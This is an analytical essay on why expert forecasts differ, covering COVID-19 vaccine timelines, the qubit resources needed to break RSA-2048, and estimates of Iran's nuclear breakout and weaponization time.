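In a phase 3 trial, researchers give half the volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then wait for enough of them to fall ill. The trial's length depends on how fast the virus is spreading around them. ABC News (2020) listed this among the reasons the timetable could run past 18 months, since researchers would have to find places where the virus was still circulating.

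A vaccine trial might enroll 30,000 volunteers, give half of them a placebo, and end after 150 cases. If the vaccine prevents 95% of cases and 0.5% of unprotected people fall ill each month, the placebo group produces 75 cases a month and the vaccinated group about four, so the trial takes just under two months. If only 0.05% fall ill each month, it takes 19 months. Two forecasters who agree about the vaccine, the funding and the regulator can therefore differ tenfold on this stage because they expect different rates of illness.

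Doubling the number of volunteers halves the wait for cases, so a larger trial can make up for a lower infection rate. But it doesn't shorten the two months of safety follow-up that every trial needs. In the example, a trial with 60,000 volunteers would have enough cases after one month, and the company would still have to wait another month to complete the safety follow-up.

Infections in the United States climbed steeply in the autumn of 2020, while the trials were running. Successful lockdowns would have delayed the results by reducing infections. SARS was a more extreme case. Akpan notes that it faded before any vaccine could get through trials. Nobody in April could have known the infection rate in October, and few of the published estimates mentioned it.

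### The Kane survey

In late June 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists how long a COVID-19 vaccine would take (*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). Half had worked with vaccines for 25 years or more. Twenty were academics, six worked in industry and two in government, and 20 of the 28 were based in Canada. The researchers found them through one co-author's contacts and review articles in medical journals, so the group was not a random sample.

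The survey avoided the vagueness of most media quotations by naming three separate milestones. Each expert gave a soonest, best and latest date for each one. Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020) reports the group averages:

| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A field study with at least 5,000 participants reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
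| A vaccine is available to those at highest risk in the US and/or Canada | February 2021 | March/April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| A vaccine is available to the general public in the US and/or Canada | June 2021 | September/October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021 |

All three events came before the average "soonest" date. These misses were largely the same error, because an early trial result brings everything after it forward. The best guess was about four months too late for the trial and five or six months too late for general availability. The experts expected six or seven months to pass between those two milestones, and about five did. They were nearly right about how long authorisation, production and delivery would take, and most of their error came from the trial.

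Part of that error may have been reasonable caution. The median expert gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit, which would have meant waiting for another candidate. A best guess that allows for this will look too late whenever the first trial succeeds. The possibility of failure does not explain the error in the "soonest" dates, which should already have assumed success. But Kane and colleagues attached no probability to "soonest", so it is hard to say how wrong those dates were. Some of the 28 experts will also have given earlier dates than the average.

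The word "available" is also ambiguous. Every American adult could book a vaccination from April 2021, but the government expected to have enough doses for all of them only by the end of May. If "available" means that there are enough doses for every adult, the experts' earliest date of June was almost right.

Later forecasts were not much more accurate. In October 2020, two months before the first authorisation, the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* used expert interviews and a mathematical model to estimate a 50% chance of a vaccine by the end of April 2021.

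### Authorisation and general availability

The first US authorisation came nine months after Fauci's Senate testimony on 3 March 2020, and all adults were eligible after 13 and a half months. The FDA granted a full licence in August 2021, after more than 17 months. His estimate of 12 to 18 months was therefore too long for authorisation but about right for adult eligibility and full licensing. Since he had spoken of deployment, it is fair to judge his estimate by general availability, though the trials, which he expected to take up most of the time, finished sooner than he thought.

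The date from which the estimate was counted also moved. In mid-May, MSNBC reported that experts still thought a vaccine for the public was at least 12 to 18 months away. Counted from then, the range runs from May to November 2021, and the public had a vaccine a few weeks before it began. In the same report, Offit thought it possible that people would be getting a vaccine by the middle or end of 2021, which was close to the timetable he had ridiculed in March.

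MSNBC contrasted those experts' views with Trump's new promise of a vaccine by the end of the year. He was right if he meant authorisation, but most people could not get a vaccine by then. His March forecast of three to four months was wrong in either sense, because no company had finished a phase 3 trial by July.

Fauci's estimates depended on whether he was giving the best case or the realistic one, and on whether he meant when a vaccine would be ready or when it would reach people. The Hospitalist quoted him as saying that a vaccine could come by December or January if everything went well, but that the realistic timetable was still 12 to 18 months. Michigan Public's *Fauci Says He's 'Optimistic' Americans Will Get Coronavirus Vaccine Next Year* (2020) reported that he told lawmakers in July that a vaccine could be ready for distribution by the end of the year and reach Americans in 2021.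 Both predictions proved correct, except that some doses were given in the last two weeks of December.

Headlines often blurred the difference between developing a vaccine and supplying it to most people. The title of Duke University School of Medicine's *COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 highly unlikely, experts caution* (2020) proved wrong, but three specialists in the article correctly predicted scientific progress by the end of the year and manufacturing problems before most people could have a dose. Manufacturing then replaced the trials as the bottleneck. GAO found a shortage of plants that could seal vaccine into vials, and one manufacturer waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

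Some of the long forecasts were wrong. By 27 March 2021 the US government had distributed about 180 million doses, so the doubts about reaching industrial scale within 18 months had proved wrong, as had the customary estimate of ten years. Porges's estimate of a less than 20% chance that a vaccine would be widely available in 2021 looks poor for the United States but much better for the world as a whole, since most people in low-income countries had not had a first dose by the end of that year.

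### Doses and efficacy

Forecasters also had to decide how good a vaccine must be to count. In June 2020 the FDA set the minimum at 50% efficacy, meaning half as many cases among vaccinated people as among those given a placebo. The first two vaccines had about 95% efficacy. An expert who expected efficacy nearer the minimum had good reason to fear that a trial would fail. Such a vaccine would also have required many more doses to do the same good.

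Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, enough to give 150 million people two doses each. That would protect about 142 million people at 95% efficacy, but only 75 million at 50%, the minimum standard. Protecting 142 million people with a 50% vaccine would have taken about 570 million doses. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target. Protecting as many people with a 50% vaccine would have taken 121 million doses.

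If the goal was to stop the epidemic altogether, more doses could not make up for a less effective vaccine. GAO says that typically 70 to 90% of a population must be immune before a disease stops spreading easily. With a 95% effective vaccine, a country would have to vaccinate between 74 and 95% of its people. With a 50% effective one, it could vaccinate everybody and still fall short, unless infections supplied the rest of the immunity. This calculation is simplified, because the trials measured protection against illness, not infection, but it shows why forecasters could have very different dates in mind for "enough vaccine".

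Companies made the same trade when choosing doses. One told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest dose that worked, so it chose one with the greatest chance of success and accepted that it might be using more vaccine per person than necessary. Once supplies arrived, governments also had to decide how much vaccine to give each person. Giving one dose instead of two would reach twice as many people, and would protect more people overall if one dose gave more than half the protection of two. The FDA judged that the trials could not show whether it did and kept to the two-dose schedule, while Britain delayed second doses to give more people a first.

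## When a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 encryption

RSA-2048 is a widely used way to encrypt data and sign documents electronically. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers into a 617-digit number, but no ordinary computer can recover the primes in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do so. Nobody has yet built one that is large and reliable enough, and published estimates of when one will exist range from 2030 to the late 2040s.

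We can't yet check these forecasts against an outcome. But physicists can calculate how the number of qubits needed depends on their quality, while nobody could calculate a similar trade-off between quantity and quality for Soviet factories.

### How many physical qubits make a logical one

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, or quantum bits. A physical qubit is a single device, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or an atom held in place by a laser. Designers typically assume that one in 1,000 operations on physical qubits goes wrong, but factoring a 2048-bit number takes billions of operations. They therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, and to repeatedly check for errors and correct them.

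The best-known way to do this is the surface code, which arranges physical qubits in a square grid and connects each to its nearest neighbours. The size of the grid is its distance, d, and a larger distance lets the logical qubit survive more errors at once. A standard approximation for the chance that a logical qubit fails during one cycle of checks is:

logical error per cycle ≈ 0.1 × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

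Here p is the error rate of the physical qubits and p_th is the threshold, about 1%, below which error correction works. Each logical qubit needs about 2d² physical qubits.

Suppose the target is one failure in a trillion cycles, or 10^−12. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, p/p_th is 0.1, so the exponent must be 11. That requires a code distance of 21, or about 880 physical qubits per logical qubit.

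Breaking RSA-2048 takes a stricter target. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, noisy qubits, counts about 69 trillion opportunities for a logical qubit to fail in each run of the algorithm. With a failure rate of 10^−12 there would be about 70 failures per run, so he aims for 10^−15. The formula gives these costs for the two targets:

| Physical error rate | Distance for 10^−12 | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Distance for 10^−15 | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
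|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73 | 10,700 | 93 | 17,300 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 880 | 27 | 1,460 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 240 | 13 | 340 |

Gidney's own projections give a distance of 25 for the middle row, close to the formula's 27.

Making a logical qubit 1,000 times more reliable takes only 40 to 65% more physical qubits. The error rate of the physical qubits matters far more. Cutting it from 0.5% to 0.1% reduces the number needed about twelvefold, though a further tenfold cut, to 0.01%, reduces it only about fourfold. The number rises steeply as the error rate approaches the threshold above which extra qubits make the result worse. At 0.9%, one logical qubit good enough for RSA-2048 would take about 750,000 physical qubits. Above the threshold, no number of qubits is enough, whereas in the formula N^λ × q for workers, a larger N always increases the total.

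Experimenters are working in the steep part of this range. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* that neutral-atom machines have operated at half the threshold error rate and could reach a tenth of it. These two rates correspond to the first and second rows of the table.

### Counting qubits or watching error rates

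Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 physical qubits with an error rate of 0.5% and doubles the number of qubits every year. Breaking RSA-2048 takes about 1,400 logical qubits, not counting workspace. A forecaster who tracks the number of qubits and assumes the error rate will stay at 0.5% calculates that the laboratory needs 24 million physical qubits, which it would reach in 14.6 years. A colleague who tracks error rates expects them to fall to 0.1%, so he calculates that it needs two million and estimates 11 years. If he expected 0.01%, the laboratory would need about 470,000 and his estimate would be 8.9 years.

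The highest and lowest requirements differ fiftyfold, but the dates differ by less than six years because a quantity that doubles every year grows fiftyfold in 5.7 years. If doubling took two years, the three estimates would be 29, 22 and 18 years. If the laboratory added the same number of qubits every year, the waits would also differ about fiftyfold. The forecasters' assumption about growth therefore matters at least as much as their assumption about quality.

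A forecast based only on the number of qubits can also be too short. The estimate that one million qubits are enough assumes an error rate of 0.1%. Someone relying on that estimate would expect this laboratory to succeed in ten years, but if its error rate remains at 0.5%, it will need another four or five.

Steady doubling may be a poor assumption. In Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days*, Michael Murphy of the encryption company Arqit says quantum computing has no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. He expects progress to come in large, unpredictable steps instead.

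### From a billion qubits to a million

While engineers have been adding qubits, theorists have been reducing the number needed to break RSA-2048. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists a 2012 estimate of one billion physical qubits and presents a design that would need 20 million qubits and eight hours. Six years later, Gidney reduced the requirement to under a million qubits running for less than a week. He kept the 2019 hardware assumptions: a square grid with connections only between neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, one microsecond for each cycle of error checks, and ten microseconds for the control system to react.

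Gidney achieved most of the reduction by changing the arithmetic and the storage. A new way of calculating with approximate numbers cut the logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400. Most of these are idle at any moment, so he packed 1,280 of them into dense storage that uses 430 physical qubits for each. Another 131 stay active and use 1,352 each, and the workspace takes about 170,000 more. The total is just under 900,000, which he rounds up to a million to allow for unforeseen inefficiencies.

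The newer design is slower. It needs about ten runs of 12 hours each, or about five days in total. Allowing more time did little to reduce the number of qubits, because a six-day version in the 2019 paper still needed 16 million.

From 2012 to 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from about a billion to about a million, halving about every 16 months. A forecaster who expects that trend to continue will give a much earlier date than one who treats a million as fixed. If quantum computers have 1,000 good qubits today and that number doubles every year, they will reach a million in ten years, but they will need under six if the requirement keeps halving at the same pace. Gidney, who made the 2025 estimate, could see no way to cut it by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions.

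### The 2026 estimates

Three teams changed those assumptions in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 qubits could factor the number in about a month. It assumes the same 0.1% error rate and one-microsecond cycle but replaces the surface code with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. These codes need connections between qubits that are not neighbours.

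Those connections may be hard to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a Google paper, points out that the design needs ten connections per qubit, some of them crossing, and that nobody has demonstrated even a simpler scheme with seven in superconducting devices. It adds that the codes still lack thorough simulations and efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred.

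Webster and colleagues also calculated how many qubits slower machines would need. With a cycle of one millisecond, breaking RSA-2048 in a month would take 9.5 million qubits at an error rate of 0.1%, which they consider typical of neutral atoms, or 2.7 million at 0.01%, which they consider typical of trapped ions. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore reduces the number of qubits by about as much as it does in the surface-code formula. Speed matters even more, since a cycle 1,000 times slower raises the number of qubits about a hundredfold at the same error rate.

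Cain and colleagues estimate that about 102,000 neutral-atom qubits could break RSA-2048 in 97 days, assuming the same one-millisecond cycle and a similar error rate. The design from Webster's team would need about 90 times as many qubits but finish in about a third of the time. Cain's estimate relies on moving atoms during the calculation, so that distant ones can interact, and on running many logical operations in parallel. The "10,000 qubits" in the paper's title refers to breaking elliptic-curve encryption, which uses shorter keys. A machine with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms could also factor RSA-2048, but it would take years.

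*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22,593 qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days, the lowest recent qubit count for a run lasting days. A cat qubit is a superconducting device designed to suppress bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of error, in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. Most of the error correction can then go to the other kind. The estimate assumes that a qubit lasts about 100 years between bit-flips. The longest time announced by the company behind the design is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*.

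That shortfall is more than a millionfold, but compensating for it would take surprisingly few extra qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that if bit-flips came about once an hour, an extra layer of correction would raise the requirement to about 45,000 qubits, about double the number needed if bit-flips were almost a million times rarer. In the surface code, by contrast, an error rate only five times higher can require 12 times as many qubits. Forecasters who agree about the quality of future hardware may therefore still disagree about the date because they expect different designs to succeed.

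| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to factor | Main hardware assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Neighbour connections, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month | Connections between distant qubits |
| Cain and colleagues | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle |
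| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 100 years between bit-flips |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 610,530 | 1.25 hours | Same |

CHIP.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) warns against reading the fall from 20 million to 23,000 as a nearly 1,000-fold improvement in hardware, because the calculations are for different machines. It also notes that the cat-qubit paper has not been peer reviewed and that Alice & Bob, the company behind it, has an interest in promoting its approach. Webster's and Cain's teams work for quantum companies too. All three calculations may still be right, but each shows what a machine would need if the company's preferred design worked.

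### Decoders, links and manufacturing

A forecaster might think the bottleneck is decoding speed rather than the number or quality of qubits. During the calculation, an ordinary computer has to decode the results of the error checks and decide what to do next. Most of these estimates allow it ten microseconds. If decoding takes longer, every step that depends on the result is delayed.

Links between modules are another candidate. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University, named their quality as an obstacle for superconducting machines. They matter less when the work can be divided into separate runs, which need no quantum connection between them. The 1.25-hour version of the cat-qubit design uses ten machines, presumably because the algorithm needs about ten such runs. Webster's design, by contrast, needs physical links between blocks of qubits within each processing unit.

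Manufacturing is a third reason the estimates differ. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms at once but have calculated with at most 500. The operations that entangle atoms need intense laser light and have worked only on regions of a few hundred atoms. Another group has made 360,000 laser traps but has not yet put atoms in them. Each achievement covers one part of the problem, and a working machine needs all the parts together.

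The estimated date depends on which design a forecaster assumes. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM aims to build a machine with 100,000 qubits by 2033. That would be enough for Webster's design, if IBM could also achieve the connections and error rate it requires, but only a tenth of what Gidney's design needs. If IBM then doubled the number of qubits every two years, it would reach a million around 2040. Two forecasters who both believe IBM's target could therefore give dates seven years apart.

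### The Global Risk Institute survey

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, and the security firm evolutionQ conduct the longest-running survey of expert opinion on this question. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, surveyed 26 experts on the chance that someone would build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. Their estimates averaged 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within 15.

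Of the six designs in the table above, only the 20-million-qubit machine and the largest cat-qubit machine meet the time limit. Gidney's design needs five days, though ten copies running in parallel, with about nine million qubits in all, could finish in about 12 hours. An expert who took the limit literally would have had to expect a much larger machine than an expert who had "under a million qubits" in mind.

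The range of 28 to 49% comes from the answer form rather than the spread of opinion. The experts chose from broad bands of probability, the middle one running from 30 to 70%, and the analysts averaged the answers twice, once reading the bands pessimistically and once optimistically. On the optimistic reading, the average passes 50% just after ten years, or about 2035. On the pessimistic reading, it does so just before 15 years, or about 2040, so the same answers give dates about five years apart.

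The individual answers varied far more. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, a review with the same title as the survey, gives the details:

| Horizon | How the 26 experts answered |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 gave 5% or less, 13 gave about 50% or more, and 6 of those gave over 70% |
| 15 years | 18 gave about 50% or more, and 15 of those called it at least "likely" |
| 20 years | 24 gave about 50% or more, and nearly half of all the experts gave over 99% |

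About a quarter of the experts thought a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 was very unlikely within ten years, and about another quarter thought it was likely. They nearly agreed on how likely one was within 20 years.

The experts' average estimate of the chance of such a computer within ten years has risen quickly. On the optimistic reading, it was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, according to Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*. Ivezic gives 34% for 2024 and 49% for 2025. But the number of respondents fell from 37 to 26 between 2023 and 2025, so one person can now move the average by almost four percentage points. The ten-year window also moves forward each year, and experts gave higher chances for the mid-2030s in the 2019 to 2021 surveys than in 2025.

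Ivezic, who runs a quantum-security consultancy, prefers to track engineering progress directly. He notes that the 2026 papers appeared after the survey closed, so its answers may already be out of date. Some of the gap between the survey and newer forecasts may therefore come from new information. But a resource estimate gives only the size of the machine needed, so forecasters still have to judge when engineers will build it.

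Secret research also adds uncertainty to the survey's estimates. None of the respondents was based in China. Of the 22 who answered a question about covert research, most thought it could shift the date by two years or more. Forecasts of the first machine anywhere could therefore differ by years from forecasts of the first one the public hears about.

Other recent forecasts include dates both earlier and later than the survey's. In *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, Forrester expects a quantum computer to break RSA-2048 by 2030. Project Eleven (2026), which works to protect blockchains from quantum attack, gives a baseline of 2033, an optimistic date of 2030 and a pessimistic date of 2042. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the risk to cryptocurrencies, gives about a one-in-six chance by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050, which puts its median around 2047. Counted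 from 2026, these central dates are four, seven and 21 years away.

Part of that fivefold range may arise because the estimates are for breaking different kinds of encryption. Cryptocurrencies use elliptic-curve encryption, and the cat-qubit team estimates that breaking it would take about 30,000 qubits but only an hour, compared with three days for RSA-2048. On a slow machine, that difference could determine whether an attack is practical. But the difference in targets cannot explain why *Quantum Horizon* has the latest date, because an easier target should make the date earlier.

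### Migration deadlines

Governments have already set dates for replacing RSA with post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, would discourage the use of vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Canada told federal departments to draft plans by April 2026 and to move their high-priority systems by the end of 2031. The European Commission wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish by the end of 2030. Regulators are pressing banks to replace RSA-2048 by 2035.

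Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports NIST's dates because, he writes, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." Readers often mistake these dates for official forecasts of when the machine will arrive.

The deadline for replacing encryption has to come before a quantum computer is likely to arrive, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Under Mosca's rule, data is at risk whenever x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until the machine exists. An organisation that must keep its data secret for ten years and needs five years to replace its encryption would already be too late to protect all its data from a machine that arrived in 2040.

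Since nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, an official also has to choose how much risk to accept. Suppose she sees a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040, 14 years from 2026, and uses the same lognormal distribution as earlier, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. This implies a 10% chance by about mid-2033. If she will accept no more than that risk for data that must stay secret for three years, she needs the new encryption in place by 2030. For data that must stay secret for ten years, the deadline would have been 2023.

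The same forecast therefore supports deadlines seven years apart, both at least ten years earlier than its median date. Deadlines also depend on how quickly organisations can replace their systems. A government that moves its deadline from 2035 to 2030 may have learned something about quantum computers, found that the replacement will be easier than it expected, or decided to protect data that must stay secret for longer.

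## How long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon, 2025 to 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Just before the American attack, published estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon ran from 15 days to three years. Just after it, officials claimed to have set Iran back by anything from a few months to "many years". No outcome can settle the dispute, because Iran has not built a weapon and its enemies have since bombed it again. But the published figures are detailed enough to show which of them really conflict.

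### Breakout time and time to a weapon

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It leaves out weaponization, which is turning that uranium into a weapon. Politicians often conflate the two. In June 2025 President Trump said that Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb. Sherman (2025), who checked the claim for PolitiFact, found that Iran was close to having the uranium, but that experts expected a launch-ready bomb to take from months to two years.

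Official estimates of breakout time fell sharply while those of weaponization time stayed about the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal kept breakout time at a year or more, and US intelligence agencies thought weaponization would also take a year. They assumed Iran could do both at once, so they estimated about a year for a weapon. By March 2022 Iran had gone well past the limits, and a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week. A month later the department still put weaponization at about a year.

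Breakout time had fallen about fiftyfold, but the estimated time to a weapon had not changed, because analysts assumed that enrichment and weaponization would happen in parallel, and weaponization now took longer. If they had assumed that weaponization would start only after enrichment finished, the same change would have cut the total from two years to one.

In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon. He didn't explain his assumptions, so nobody outside government can tell whether he had new information, assumed a faster route or meant a different endpoint.

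### What counted as a weapon before the strikes

Mossad estimated that Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. According to CSIS, US intelligence thought enriching the uranium alone would take one to two weeks, which would leave only one to eight days for everything else. Mossad must have assumed that Iran had already done most of the weapons work, or could finish it during enrichment, so that enrichment was the bottleneck. The Americans, who thought a deliverable weapon was at least three months away, expected most of the weapons work to come after enrichment and to take up most of that time.

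The White House preferred an estimate close to Israel's. *Mossad Says Iran 15 Days from Bomb* (Barnes, 2025) reported that the White House spokeswoman said Iran would need "a couple of weeks", and that some American officials thought this echoed material from Mossad. Other officials told the *New York Times* that American spy agencies had not changed their view and still expected it to take several months or up to a year, according to the newspaper Al-Quds.

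Several more American estimates came out around the same time. *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear weapon*, from CBS News, describes an intelligence summary that the Joint Chiefs of Staff received on the day Trump ordered the strikes. It also quotes testimony about breakout time from General Michael Kurilla, head of US Central Command. In Michigan Public's *Israeli and U.S. intelligence differ on status of Iran's nuclear program*, David Albright, a former UN inspector, estimated how long Iran would need to build a rudimentary bomb. The Reuters reporters Slattery, Landay and Banco later obtained the intelligence agencies' pre-war estimate, and Ynet ran their story in full as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

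| Who made the estimate | Endpoint | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kurilla | Uranium for one simple weapon | 1 week |
| Mossad | Crude device | 15 days |
| US agencies, as reported by Reuters | Uranium and a finished bomb | 3 to 6 months |
| Summary for the Joint Chiefs | Nuclear device, if nothing causes delay | 3 to 8 months |
| Albright | Rudimentary bomb | About 6 months |
| US agencies, as reported by the *New York Times* | Nuclear weapon | Several months to a year |
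| US assessment, as reported by CNN | Weapon that Iran could deliver to a chosen target | Up to 3 years |

The longest estimate is about 70 times the shortest estimate for a device. Much of the difference arises because the estimates use different endpoints and different standards for how good the weapon has to be. In a CNN report carried by News-Press NOW, experts thought Iran could make a crude weapon within months, but that a working delivery system could take much longer. If a crude bomb takes six months and a deliverable one takes three years, requiring a deliverable bomb makes the estimate six times as long.

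The other factor of 12, between 15 days and six months, is harder to explain because both figures are for a crude bomb. CSIS attributes the gap between Mossad and the Americans to their different endpoints, but the Congressional Research Service defines the usual US endpoint as a device suitable for an explosive test, well short of a warhead on a missile. The Americans had also considered a cruder weapon. Israel Hayom's *Iran preparing for rapid nuclear weapon development* (2025) relays a *New York Times* report that Iranian engineers were looking for a shortcut, which even the officials who warned of it thought would take months. So Mossad and the Americans probably disagreed about how much weapons work Iran had left to do.

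Kurilla thought Iran could make enough uranium for one weapon in a week and enough for ten in three weeks. But the extra uranium would not help if the design did not work, because every bomb would have the same flaw.

### The decision to build

Nearly all these estimates count from the day Iran decides to build a weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not authorised it. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said in June that Iran was already working on one in secret and "marching very quickly". If he was right, Iran had already done some of the work, so the American estimates were too long even if the analysts had timed every stage correctly.

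Some American officials thought it mattered little that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Just Security's *Why War, Why Now* reports that John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards down the field. The decision matters less if Iran can build a weapon soon after making it. If Iran needs six months, other governments have a fair chance of noticing and responding, but with 15 days they might not. People who accepted Mossad's 15-day estimate therefore had good reason to worry, even though others were reassured by the intelligence that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

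The attacks may also have made Iran more likely to decide to build a weapon. American officials worried about this in June 2025. A year later, The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*, a weaker source, reported that Western officials thought Iran was more likely than before the war to pursue a weapon in secret.

Suppose that before the strikes an official saw a 5% chance that Iran would start building a weapon immediately, and expected the work to take six months. After the strikes, she raises the chance to 15% and the duration to a year. Her estimate of how long Iran would take has doubled, but if we ignore later starts and delays, her estimate of the chance that Iran has a weapon within a year has tripled.

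### What the estimates timed after the strikes

On 23 June 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) completed a classified first assessment of the damage, and it leaked the next day. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports the assessment's main finding and the claims that followed. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* adds an estimate by two independent experts, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis.

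| Who made the estimate | Duration | What it timed |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | "Maybe a few months" | Delay to the nuclear programme |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear inspectors | A "matter of months" | Restarting some enrichment |
| Gabbard | "Years" | Rebuilding three damaged sites |
| Pentagon, on 2 July | One to two years | Delay to the programme |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Delay to Iran's ability to build weapons |
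| Acton and Lewis | Within a year | Time to a weapon |

Gabbard and the DIA could both have been right. Iran might need years to restore three large sites but still be able to make one bomb much sooner, using surviving equipment and uranium it had already enriched. Estimates of the Soviet program in the 1940s had a similar problem, because a first bomb and a stockpile take different amounts of time. Grossi's figure is for something smaller still, a fraction of the enrichment capacity Iran had before the war.

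A delay is also different from the total time needed to build a weapon. If Iran had needed three to six months before the strikes, and the strikes delayed it by three, it would then have needed six to nine. In one article, CSIS describes the DIA finding first as a setback of several months and later as a possible weapon in nine months. The two descriptions are compatible, but a reader who mistook the nine months for the delay would arrive at a total of a year or more.

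The Israeli commission's estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. Like Acton and Lewis's, it concerned Iran's ability to build weapons, but "many years" is far longer than their one year. The commission's estimate applied only if Iran "does not get access to nuclear material", whereas Acton and Lewis assumed that Iran could use the uranium it had. Headlines rarely included this condition. The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran’s nuclear program back by months* (2025) put the Israeli belief at "several years".

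Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that Iran could not make a weapon, whatever uranium it had saved, because the strikes had destroyed a plant it needed for a later step. He was treating that step as the bottleneck instead of the uranium. His argument is reasonable if Iran had no other way of doing that step and could not build a replacement plant quickly, but he did not say how long building one would take.

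### A low-confidence assessment

The DIA had little evidence for its finding. In Nextgov's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025), a senior DIA official called the finding preliminary and "low confidence" and said nobody had yet been able to examine the sites. In Good Morning America's *Hegseth calls Trump-directed Iran strikes resounding success* (2025), Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said the agency had not coordinated its work with the rest of the intelligence community and had itself said it needed weeks to gather the data. He also said everything depended on one "linchpin assumption".

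These are equally good reasons to doubt "a few months" and to doubt a longer figure, because low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean it is too short. Just Security points out that Trump announced within hours that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, before the intelligence agencies had released any formal assessment. Hegseth conceded in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth* (2025) that no one was underground at one of the sites to assess the damage. An analyst who took the lack of evidence seriously would have widened the range in both directions.

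### If Iran can reach its uranium

The largest unknown was whether Iran could still use the uranium it had already enriched to near weapons grade, which was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Officials disagreed about whether Iran had moved it, lost it under rubble or could dig it out. In its first analysis, CSIS made two estimates of breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a weapon. It estimated roughly one to three months if Iran could still use the whole stockpile, and at least six to 12 months if the strikes had destroyed or buried it.

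This estimate depends on whether Iran can use the stockpile, and averaging the two scenarios would be misleading. Someone who gives a 60% chance that Iran can use it, and takes the middle of each range, gets an average of 4.8 months, which falls in neither range. It would be more useful to tell an official that Iran would probably need under three months but could well need more than six, and that inspectors could determine which by finding the uranium.

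The second range may also be too short. CSIS allows six months to a year to rebuild enrichment capacity, ten to 12 weeks for installation, and one or two months to enrich the material. These stages would take about nine to 17 months if done one after another. Finishing in the published six to 12 months seems to require a good deal of overlap, though the range is qualified with "at least", so the work could take longer.

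Both ranges stop at the material. To extend them to a finished weapon, suppose that weaponization takes three to six months, in line with the pre-war figure reported by Reuters, when the uranium would have needed only a week or two:

| | Iran can use the stockpile | Iran cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Material for one weapon | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Finished weapon, both tracks at once | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
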